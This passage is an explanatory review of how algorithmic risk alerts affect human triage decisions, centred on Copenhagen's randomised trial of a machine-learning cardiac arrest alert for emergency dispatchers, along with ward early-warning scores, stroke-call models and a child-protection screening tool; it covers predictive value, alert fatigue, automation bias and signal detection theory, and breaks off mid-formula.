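# How algorithmic alerts change human decisions in high-stakes triage: automation bias and alert fatigue

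## What is an algorithmic alert, and what must happen before it changes a decision?

Triage means deciding which cases need attention first, or what level of attention they need, when time or staff are short. Hospitals, emergency call centres and child-protection agencies now do this with the help of software that estimates how likely a serious outcome is for each patient, caller or child. An algorithmic alert is the warning staff see when that estimate passes a set level. Staff still have to examine the patient or send the ambulance, so an alert can help only by influencing what they do.

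### Three settings

Emergency calls leave the least time to decide. Nurses and paramedics at Copenhagen's dispatch centre handle about 130,000 calls a year, and in a few of them the patient's heart has stopped. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can coach the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way, but must recognise it from the phone call alone. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine-learning model that processes the call live and recalculates the probability of an arrest every second.

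On hospital wards, patients' vital signs often worsen about 24 hours before they die or move to intensive care, and staff sometimes fail to notice, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Many hospitals therefore combine measurements such as pulse and breathing rate into an early-warning score. When the score is high, a nurse or doctor should examine the patient at the bedside.

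Staff at a child-protection hotline hear allegations of abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. American agencies receive about four million such calls a year and cannot visit every family. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers spend minutes on each family and send an investigator in roughly 30% of cases (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have hundreds of pieces of administrative data about each family, too many to use systematically on every call. The county's tool condenses them into one score from 1 to 20, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes in detail.

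The settings also differ in what counts as a true case. A cardiac arrest alert is correct if the patient's heart has stopped at the time of the call. Ward and hotline scores predict later events that stand in for what staff care about. Transfer to intensive care stands in for deterioration, and removal from the home stands in for serious maltreatment. A hotline alert may therefore be counted as false when a child was in real danger but was not removed.

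### From a risk estimate to an alert

The algorithm outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is how high that number must be before the system alerts staff. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* lists recommended thresholds for several ward scores, such as 7 on the National Early Warning Score and 60 on the Epic Deterioration Index. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alerts. The best threshold depends on the harm of a missed case and on how many alerts staff can check, so the algorithm alone cannot determine it.

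An alert can be interruptive, stopping the user's work until they respond, or passive, only appearing on the screen. Copenhagen's dispatchers saw a conspicuous but passive warning. In Allegheny County, the tool labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk of removal from the home is 18 or higher for any child on the call, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Teams in the Colorado county could choose whether to consult a risk score and were free to decide as they liked, so their tool was a displayed score rather than an alert.

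### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Four measures describe how well an alert performs. The base rate is the share of all people or calls screened that are true cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the algorithm detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both terms also apply to a person's unaided judgement. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that flag true cases. A nurse who receives an alert mostly wants to know the PPV, which depends heavily on the base rate.

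Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the base rate of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate on one day. In this example, an imaginary score with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is applied to those 1,000 patients.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
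|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 16 out of 114, or 14%. Six alerts in every seven are false, although the score classifies nine healthy patients in ten correctly. The reason is the size of the two groups: a 10% error rate among 980 patients yields far more alerts than an 80% success rate among 20. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

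With the figures above, this gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098) = 0.14. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the same score, with the same sensitivity and specificity, produces 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a PPV of 67%.

Even a very accurate algorithm produces many false alerts when the event it detects is rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which few real tools approach. At a base rate of 2%, about a third of its alerts would be false. If specificity fell to 96%, about two thirds would be. The problem is worse in emergency calls. In Copenhagen, cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of calls, and the model's PPV was 17.8% despite a specificity of 97.4%.

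The usual summary of an algorithm's accuracy, the C-statistic or area under the curve, doesn't show this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two invented ward scores. The one with the better C-statistic (0.93 against 0.88) detects 85% of deteriorations at its most favourable threshold but generates 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. The other detects 70% with six alerts a day. They prefer the second because it is more manageable, though a hospital with staff to spare might reasonably choose the first.

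An alert with a low PPV can still be worthwhile. At a PPV of 14%, staff check about seven patients to find one who is deteriorating, which can be reasonable if a check takes a few minutes and a missed patient might die. Designers of ward scores have commonly aimed for a PPV of only 10% to 20%. It is harder to know whether staff will keep checking when about six out of seven alerts are false.

### The steps between an alert and an outcome

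A hospital can complete such a table before any nurse sees an alert. It runs the algorithm in silent mode, recording the alerts without showing them to staff, and compares them with what later happens to the patients. This measures the algorithm's accuracy, but not whether using it will do any good. In *The Last Mile*, Coiera (2019) describes "a long chain of events" between technical performance and clinical outcome, in which success at an early stage is necessary but not sufficient. For a triage alert, the chain has roughly seven steps.

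1. The alert fires in time. A warning of cardiac arrest is worth little once the caller has hung up.
2. Someone notices it. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. A new alert has to compete with that.
3. That person understands what it refers to. This is less trivial than it sounds. The Allegheny score is the highest value from two models, one for removal from the home and one for a further call to the hotline, across all the children in the case. A 19 might mean that one sibling is likely to be the subject of another call.
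4. The person believes it, at least enough to look further. Past false alerts count against it here.
5. It adds something that the person did not already know.
6. The person acts. There has to be a free bed, an investigator or a doctor who answers the page, and the moment has to suit. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose.
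7. The action helps. Coiera gives the example of software that finds thyroid cancer on scans as well as doctors do. Doctors already diagnose and treat too many harmless thyroid cancers, so finding more of them may benefit nobody.

When a true alert fails at any one of these steps, the outcome is the same as if there had been no alert. Decision theory has a compact way of putting it. The value of a piece of information is the expected benefit of what a person does with it, minus the expected benefit of what the same person would have done without it, and *The medium, the message and the measure* notes that this value is zero whenever the information leads to no change. Losses also compound along the chain. If each of the seven steps went right nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had, only 48% of true alerts would end in a better outcome. (False alerts are another matter: they can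 set off a pointless investigation or treatment, and even a dismissed one takes some attention.)

The fifth step is the easiest to overlook, because sensitivity does not measure it. This step depends on added detection, the true cases that the algorithm flags and the person would otherwise have missed. Suppose the nurses in the table had already spotted 12 of the 16 patients whom the score correctly flagged. The score then adds only four detections, and the staff must deal with 114 alerts to find those patients. Even an algorithm that outperforms the staff can change little. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, the model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts did not significantly increase the share of arrests they recognised.

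Hospitals often try to find which step failed by counting overrides. An override means dismissing an alert without doing what it advises, though Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, also count cases where the user doesn't respond. Overrides are easy to count, but the figure is easy to misread because a clinician may override an alert that repeats an earlier one or concerns a patient who is a known exception, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* observes. A nurse who acted on all 16 true alerts in the table and dismissed all 98 false ones would have an override rate of 86% despite judging every alert correctly.

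### Too little weight and too much

Alert fatigue is a fall in response to alerts that comes with exposure to many of them, especially false or uninformative ones. Staff who have learned to dismiss trivial warnings may dismiss critical ones too. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms: overload, in which people lack the time or attention to sort useful alerts from the rest, and desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert as they see it repeatedly. Cutting uninformative alerts should relieve overload, while retiring an old alert or changing how it looks might reduce desensitisation. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working criterion for when alert fatigue is present. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained drop in appropriate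 responses from a measured baseline, which is a much stricter test than a high override rate.

Automation bias is the habit of giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants, relative to other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert or wrong advice. For example, a doctor orders an invasive test because the software recommended it, although the patient's other results suggest it isn't needed. In an omission error, a person misses a case because the system did not flag it. The four patients in the table who deteriorate without an alert are at risk of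 this error if the nurse would have checked on them before the software was introduced.

These errors correspond to two ways of using an alert system. Compliance means doing what an alert advises when it fires, and reliance means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both are sensible up to a point, and how much an alert or its absence should shift someone's judgement can partly be calculated.

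Alert fatigue involves giving the algorithm too little weight, and automation bias involves giving it too much. People may also give it too little weight because of algorithm aversion, which De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast with automation bias. In algorithm aversion, people turn away from a tool after seeing it make mistakes, and a handful of mistakes might be enough. Alert fatigue and automation bias can occur together, since a nurse can dismiss most alerts and still feel reassured when no alert appears. This makes changing the threshold an awkward remedy for either problem, because raising it to spare staff some of the 98 false alerts will tend to leave more than four deteriorating patients without an alert.

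## Why did a more sensitive alert not help emergency dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest?

If a call-taker misses a cardiac arrest and no bystander starts resuscitation, the patient's chance of surviving is below 1%, according to *Saving CARDIAC ARREST patient lives with artificial intelligence* (2020), a project summary from the Australian state health agency Safer Care Victoria. Copenhagen's emergency service introduced its machine-learning alert to reduce such misses. But in the randomised trial, dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised only slightly more arrests than those who did not, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

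Blomberg and colleagues, who ran the trial, concluded that dispatchers had apparently not complied with the alerts. Their figures support a simpler explanation for much of the result, which is that dispatchers were already recognising nine in ten of the arrests that the model flagged, so the alerts could add few more. Non-compliance better explains why dispatchers became no faster.

### The model's record on old calls

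Before the trial, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran the model on recordings of the emergency calls that Copenhagen received in 2014 (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, 2019). The model, made by the Danish company Corti, transcribes each call and then classifies the text. The researchers trained it on some of the calls and tested it on others, rotating the split so that they never tested it on a call used to train it. They used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to identify which calls were cardiac arrests. They excluded arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew and those in which someone had started resuscitation before calling, which left 918 arrests among 108,607 calls.

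The model recognised 84.1% of these arrests, and the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 72.4%. This table shows how far the two overlapped.

| | Dispatcher recognised it | Dispatcher missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 655 | 117 | 772 |
| Model did not flag it | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 665 | 253 | 918 |

The model flagged 117 arrests that dispatchers missed, about 13% of all arrests. Dispatchers also missed all but 10 of the 146 arrests that the model missed. The model was faster, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for dispatchers. But it produced more false alarms, with a PPV of 20.9%, compared with 33.0% for dispatchers.

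Dispatchers had asked about consciousness in 87% of the 117 calls, compared with 96% of the arrests they recognised. The caller was away from the patient's side in a third of the 117 (counting only calls where the recording made this clear), compared with 17% of recognised arrests. An alert might prompt a dispatcher to ask a forgotten question, but it would probably help less when the caller is in another room or another town and can't answer.

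### How the trial worked

From September 2018 to December 2019, the trial ran the same model on live calls. When the model's estimate passed the threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, the dispatcher's main screen showed the words "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the trial's public register entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark, 2019). In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore a visible alert, but if they followed it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

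The trial randomised only the calls that the model flagged. An alert can't directly change a call in which it never fires, so including the unflagged calls, nearly all of the centre's total, would only have added work. Because of this design, the trial's main result concerns the arrests that the model detected, which are easier to recognise than arrests in general.

The system randomised 5,242 calls, and Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of them. Most of these, 4,283, were false alerts, with no cardiac arrest in the registry. The rest included repeat calls about the same patient, calls from the police and calls in which someone had already started resuscitation. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one. Trained evaluators listened to the recordings without knowing which group each call was in, and noted whether and when the dispatcher recognised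 the arrest.

Excluding calls after randomisation can bias a trial if the treatment affects who is excluded. This trial kept 12.3% of calls in the alert group and 12.6% in the group without it, so any such bias is probably small. It may not be zero, because the registry covers only patients on whom a bystander or ambulance crew attempted resuscitation. A patient whose arrest the dispatcher missed might be past help when the crew arrives, and the analysis would then omit that missed arrest.

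The exclusion also meant that the main comparison could not be used to measure the effects of false alerts. A false alert may lead a dispatcher to send a physician unnecessarily, or to spend time checking the patient's breathing when the real problem is something else.

### What the trial found

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
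| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Mean time to instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

The difference in recognition is 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the published counts are enough to calculate one. The standard error of the difference is

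√(0.931 × 0.069 ÷ 318 + 0.905 × 0.095 ÷ 336) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2.6. It runs from −1.6 to +6.8 points. The trial therefore can't exclude that the alert did slight harm, that it did nothing, or that it raised recognition by almost seven points.

The upper end of that range would be a large effect, because dispatchers missed few arrests even without the alert. They missed 9.5% of arrests when the alert was hidden and 6.9% when they saw it, a relative fall of 27% (95% interval from a 57% fall to a 22% rise). The trial is therefore consistent both with an alert that halved the number of missed arrests and with one that did not help.

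If the 2.6-point improvement were real and the model ran all the time, dispatchers in Copenhagen would recognise about 17 more arrests a year. The improvement was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real benefit.

Dispatchers also recognised more arrests without starting resuscitation instructions (186 across both groups) than they missed altogether (54). Some of the callers in those 186 cases may have been unable or unwilling to help, or not near the patient. Whatever the reasons, an alert that only names the condition would do little in those cases.

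### Dispatchers had little room to improve

With the alert hidden, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests that the model flagged. If dispatchers who saw the alert had always followed it, the figure would have risen to 100%, a gain of 9.5 points. Blomberg and colleagues had calculated their sample size assuming a 10-point gain, slightly more than was possible.

The trial's target of a 10-point gain in recognition came from an earlier comparison between the model and dispatchers. That comparison covered all arrests, but the trial would count only those the model flagged, which dispatchers recognise more often. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had recognised 655 of the 772 flagged arrests (84.8%), so an alert could have added at most 15 points. To gain 10, dispatchers would have had to accept two thirds of the alerts for arrests they would otherwise have missed, which was optimistic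 but possible. By the time of the trial, unaided recognition of flagged arrests had risen to 90.5%, which left at most 9.5 points to gain.

A more modest effect would have struggled too. With 654 arrests, the difference had to reach about four points to count as statistically significant, so the alert would have had to rescue more than 40% of the arrests that dispatchers were going to miss. (A trial able to detect the 2.6 points actually observed would need more than five times as many.)

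It is unclear why unaided dispatchers had improved since 2014. The two studies excluded slightly different calls, and the centre may have changed its training. The alert itself could also have contributed. The trial randomised calls, so the same dispatchers handled calls with and without a visible alert. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and applied this to calls without one. One aim stated in the trial's register entry was to separate the effect of the alerts from that of dispatchers' "increased focus" on cardiac arrest. Randomising calls can't do this, because a general increase in attention would raise recognition in both groups and leave the difference between them unchanged.

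The missed opportunity looks larger across all 169,049 calls that the model processed. These included 1,110 arrests, of which the model flagged 85.0% and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The model therefore flagged at least 83 arrests that dispatchers did not recognise. Many of those must have fallen outside the trial's analysis, since the model flagged about 940 arrests and the trial analysed 654.

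Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests among the 654 calls if they had heeded the model. In 22 of those 54 cases, the alert was on the screen and the dispatcher still didn't recognise the arrest. In the other 32, the alert was hidden from the dispatcher. The 54 are a fair estimate of how many more arrests dispatchers could have recognised by always following the alert, but only the 22 can be evidence that they disregarded it.

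### Four in five alerts were false

Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to appear on dispatchers' screens, 2,122 (82%) were false. When dispatchers themselves suspected cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the model. A dispatcher familiar with the system would have had good reason to trust a caller's description over the alert when the two conflicted.

Even when an alert was correct, the dispatcher would usually have recognised the arrest without it. In the group with hidden alerts, the model flagged 2,661 calls, and dispatchers missed the arrest in only 32 of those included in the analysis. This suggests that about one alert in 80 concerned an arrest the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. In the group that saw alerts, there would have been about 30 such calls in 16 months, or two a month for the whole centre. Many dispatchers may never have had an alert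 correct them.

Dispatchers saw only about five alerts a day across the entire centre, so alert fatigue from overload is very unlikely. They could still have become desensitised, or concluded after a few false alerts that the rest were of little use. The trial data can't confirm or rule out either explanation. The trial measured the share of false alerts, but it did not compare versions of the alert with different PPVs or track whether individual dispatchers responded less as they saw more alerts.

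Following every alert would have required fewer additional responses than the PPV suggests. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two thirds of the falsely flagged calls anyway, presumably because many of those patients were seriously ill. Sending it to the remaining 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is 28 additional responses for each of the 54 extra arrests that dispatchers could have recognised. Many emergency services might accept this increase, although the responses include physician-staffed vehicles, which may be harder to spare than ambulances.

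### The alert was about 20 seconds ahead

In the calls with a visible alert, the alert appeared on average 1.39 minutes into the call, and dispatchers recognised the arrest at 1.71 minutes. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised the arrest about 20 seconds sooner if they had followed the alert immediately. Safer Care Victoria cites a 10% fall in the odds of survival for every minute of delay, so a 20-second delay might lower the odds by about 3%. Avoiding that delay is a small benefit for one patient but could matter over hundreds of calls. The 20 seconds is also less than half of the nearly 50 seconds that dispatchers in both groups took to move from recognising an arrest to giving instructions.

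A short lead limits how much time an alert can save, but it does not explain why dispatchers saved none. In the trial, the system recorded the time of every alert, including those hidden from dispatchers. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert for those who did not. If dispatchers had acted on the alert as soon as they saw it, the 20-second delay would have been close to zero.

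Dispatchers could have recognised cardiac arrest earlier in the average call, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the result. They seem to have kept questioning the caller and reached their own conclusion at about the usual time. With four alerts in five false, it may have been sensible to spend 20 seconds asking another question or two before sending a physician and telling a relative to start chest compressions.

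### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

In 22 arrests, the trial recorded that the alert was displayed and the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest during the call, but this doesn't show that the dispatcher ignored the alert. Some dispatchers might have overlooked the message while typing, and others might have read it, asked whether the patient was breathing and received a misleading answer. Such answers are common in this work. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest and found that the most frequently reported obstacle was agonal breathing, the gasping that continues in 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. When an alert gives no explanation, the dispatcher has to choose between trusting it and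 trusting a witness who says the patient is breathing.

Compliance with an alert may also have been hard to hear on the recordings. Dispatchers were instructed to respond to an alert by sending vehicles, but the main outcome was whether people listening to the call judged that the dispatcher had recognised the arrest. A dispatcher who sent the physician's car as a precaution, without mentioning cardiac arrest or resuscitation, may have followed the instructions and still been counted as missing the arrest. The trial's listed outcomes did not include which vehicles the dispatcher sent.

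Blomberg and colleagues suggest that dispatchers needed more confidence in the model, and say that in hindsight they should have provided more education, but the trial did not measure trust, fatigue or dispatchers' understanding of the system. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses the Copenhagen model as an example of software that does not explain its output. She considers poor training, lack of trust, the missing explanation and the many false alerts as possible causes, but points out that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers did not comply. Advice to add explanations or training is therefore based on a reasonable guess about the cause.

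The conditions of the trial may have made the alert easier to ignore than it would be in ordinary use. The servers were too small, so the model processed only 74.7% of calls. It missed 15% of the arrests in those calls, and the trial hid half of the remaining alerts. Fewer than a third of arrests could therefore have triggered an alert on screen. Dispatchers had to be able to work without the system and had little chance to get used to it. If a service showed every alert, dispatchers might follow the alerts more often or depend more on the software, but the trial results don't show which.

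### How reliable is the trial report?

The downtime was more a practical failure than a statistical one. According to Blomberg and colleagues, it was spread randomly over the day and affected calls about cardiac arrest and other calls equally, so it should not have favoured either group. They extended the trial to compensate, but still analysed 654 arrests, fewer than the 712 they had calculated they needed.

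Blomberg and colleagues state that they registered the trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began. The register lists it as first posted on 27 December 2019, four days before the last calls. Researchers register trials in advance so that readers can check whether they changed the outcome or the exclusions after seeing the data. The local ethics committee had waived the requirement to register, and the registered main outcome matches the published one, but an entry this late can't show that the researchers chose that outcome beforehand.

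The article also has some small inconsistencies. The text gives recognition with the alert as 93.1%, which is correct for 296 of 318, but a table gives 93.7%. Where the text reports time to recognition, it swaps the two groups' numbers of recognised arrests. An ordinary two-sided test on the published counts gives a P value of about .23 instead of the published .15. None of this changes the conclusion, because the difference is not significant with either P value.

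The groups also differed slightly by chance. The caller could not reach the patient in 5.4% of calls with the alert and 2.4% of those without, which would have made arrests harder to recognise in the alert group. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had missed almost half of the flagged arrests in which the caller could not reach the patient. But bystander-witnessed arrests, which dispatchers also miss more often, were more common in the group without the alert. These imbalances are too small to reverse the result, though they could noticeably change the 2.6-point difference.

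How far the result applies elsewhere depends mainly on how well dispatchers there already recognise cardiac arrest. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite an earlier review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of cardiac arrests, ranging from 46% to 98% between studies. A service near the bottom of that range misses a far larger share of arrests than Copenhagen did, so an alert could help more there. But no randomised trial had tested an alert in such a service by June 2024, when they last searched the literature. The Copenhagen trial was the only one they found on any method of improving recognition.

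### Stroke calls and a second cardiac arrest project

Strokes are harder than cardiac arrests to recognise by telephone, so call-takers miss more of them that an alert could catch. Almutairi, Wirawan and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, found seven studies of ways to help call-takers recognise strokes, none of them a randomised trial. In one, a Danish model had a sensitivity of 63.0% and a PPV of 24.9%, compared with 52.7% and 17.1% for call-takers. Almutairi and colleagues describe this as improving the identification of strokes during calls, but the study was retrospective. It compared the model's answers with decisions that call-takers had already made, and Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model had looked just as promising in retrospective testing.

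In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) developed a model for the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. It combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital records and prescriptions. The researchers identified 14 calls in which operators had not suspected an ongoing stroke. The model flagged six of these from the transcript alone and nine when it also had the records. This is an encouraging sign that software could detect more of the strokes operators miss if it has information they lack, whereas software that uses only the conversation may miss the same ones.

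Fourteen calls are too few to estimate a rate, and Iversen and colleagues warn against drawing numerical conclusions from them. The model was less useful when operators had wrongly suspected a stroke. It ruled out stroke in nine of these 41 calls and wrongly predicted one in the other 32. Iversen and colleagues did not compare the model with operators over the full set of calls, so its overall benefit is unknown.

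The sample makes the model's alerts look more accurate than they would be in practice. Strokes made up 23% of the 2,980 calls because the researchers deliberately included many. At that base rate, a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 79.6% gave a PPV of 54.1%. Bergen's centre receives about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and the study's registry data include about 415 stroke patients a year whom the centre was the first to assess, which implies a base rate of roughly 0.7%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would fall to about 3%, and operators would receive more than 30 alerts a day, nearly all false. Iversen and colleagues had not yet adjusted the threshold, and a higher one would produce fewer alerts but miss more strokes.

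The main project on cardiac arrest to follow Copenhagen's is AIDE, in the Australian state of Victoria. Safer Care Victoria estimated that call-takers miss 15% to 20% of arrests, or about 1,000 people a year. Ambulance Victoria and Monash University designed AIDE to convert calls to text, estimate the probability of an arrest and display it to the call-taker, who then accepts or rejects the advice. Asking for an explicit answer would show which alerts call-takers had considered and rejected, which the Copenhagen trial could not establish for its 22 missed arrests.

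The designers also planned to use those answers to train the model further. This could make the model worse at finding the arrests that people miss if the software treated every rejection as a correction. Many rejected alerts would be false, but some would be true, like the 22 that Copenhagen's dispatchers saw during arrests they did not recognise. The designers would need to check the answers against confirmed diagnoses, which they already planned to use for the initial training.

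iTnews' *Victoria to run AI on triple zero calls to detect heart attacks* reported a state grant of A$1.36 million for AIDE and a forecast that it would save 185 more lives each year. Call-takers missed about 1,000 arrests a year, so even if the alert led them to recognise all of these, almost one in five of the patients would have to survive to meet the forecast. In August 2021 Safer Care Victoria announced that early results showed quicker identification of arrests, but it gave no figures and expected final outcomes in March 2022. In April 2022 Australia's Heart Foundation still described a randomised trial of AIDE as future work.

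## When does a more sensitive alert lead people to catch fewer cases?

When a hospital lowers an alert's threshold, the algorithm flags more critical patients but also raises more false alerts. If staff then act on a smaller share of alerts, they may find fewer critical patients than before. This happens when that share, called compliance, falls by a larger factor than the increase in flagged patients whom staff would have missed without an alert. In experiments, compliance falls when most alerts are false, but mainly among people who can't check the alerts or are too busy to.

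### How a threshold trades missed cases for false alerts

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of how a detector, human or automatic, uses imperfect evidence to sort cases into two groups. It represents the evidence about each patient as a single number. Critical patients tend to have higher numbers than others, but the groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

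Two quantities describe the detector. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, which measures how well the evidence separates them. The second, the criterion, is the number above which the detector treats a patient as critical. An algorithm's criterion is its alert threshold, and a nurse's is how ill a patient must look before the nurse acts. Anyone can move a criterion, but this only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Raising d′ takes better measurements or better software.

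In this invented example, a hospital has 10,000 patients, 100 of them critical. Without an alert, staff miss 20 of the critical patients. The hospital can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 90% |
| True alerts | 85 | 95 |
| False alerts | 257 | 990 |
| PPV | 25% | 9% |
| Flagged among the 20 that staff miss | 10 | 15 |

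If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, d′ is 2.98 for Model A and 2.93 for Model B. The models are therefore almost equally good at distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't, and Model B is in effect Model A with a lower threshold. The lower threshold produces 10 more true alerts and 733 more false ones.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is

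β = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a missed case]

β is the likelihood of evidence exactly at the threshold if the patient is critical, divided by its likelihood if the patient is not. With a base rate of 1%, the first bracket is 99. Model A's threshold has a β of about 3.9, which would be best if missing a critical patient were about 26 times as bad as a false alert. Model B's β is about 0.6, which would be best if a miss were about 170 times as bad.

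### How an alert should shift a person's judgement

That calculation treats the algorithm as if it acted alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in which a person reviews the alerts, as on a flight deck or in a power plant control room. They modelled the person and the software as two detectors receiving noisy, partly overlapping evidence about the same events. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the software its best balance of errors, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best combined results. Designers could improve overall performance considerably by setting the threshold to account for the operator's workload.

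An ideal user would combine an alert with their own evidence by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new information. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after an alert = odds before it × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

In the example, if a nurse knows nothing else about a patient, the odds that the patient is critical are 1 to 99 before any alert. An alert from Model A multiplies those odds by about 33, to roughly 1 to 3, which is equivalent to its PPV of 25%. An alert from Model B multiplies them by 9.5, to roughly 1 to 10, equivalent to its PPV of 9%.

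The nurse also observes the patient directly, and an alert should change how strong the signs of critical illness must be before the nurse acts. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, a nurse without software should act only on signs at least 99 times as likely in a critical patient as in a non-critical one. That threshold would fall to 3 times after a Model A alert and 10 times after a Model B alert. When no alert appears, it would rise to about 640 times with Model A and 1,800 times with Model B.

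In a hospital, missing a case is usually much worse than making an unnecessary check. If it were 20 times as bad, each of those figures would be divided by 20. The nurse should then act on a Model A alert unless the patient's appearance was at least 6.6 times as likely in someone who is fine as in someone who is ill. For a Model B alert, a ratio of about two would be enough to justify dismissing it. An ideal user would therefore dismiss more of Model B's alerts, so lower compliance with them isn't necessarily a mistake.

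These figures apply when the nurse and the algorithm have separate evidence. If both are reacting to the same fast pulse, the alert mostly repeats information the nurse has already considered, so it should shift the nurse's judgement less.

Real users tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, report that earlier research favoured this "sluggish" adjustment as the explanation for people's poor use of automated aids. The shortfall persists with very good software. Users often do worse than they would if they combined their own judgement with the aid's in the statistically ideal way, so Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied people using an aid that was right 93% of the time.

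In a later experiment, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, the same researchers varied the aid's accuracy. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. People still came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid, since ignoring a nearly useless aid loses almost nothing, but they fell short of it with the better aids. They fell even further short in a more realistic task, according to *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021).

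### How many cases an alert can add

An alert adds a detection only when the algorithm flags a case that staff would have missed and they then comply. The gain is

added detections = true cases × share that staff miss × share of those that the algorithm flags × compliance in those cases

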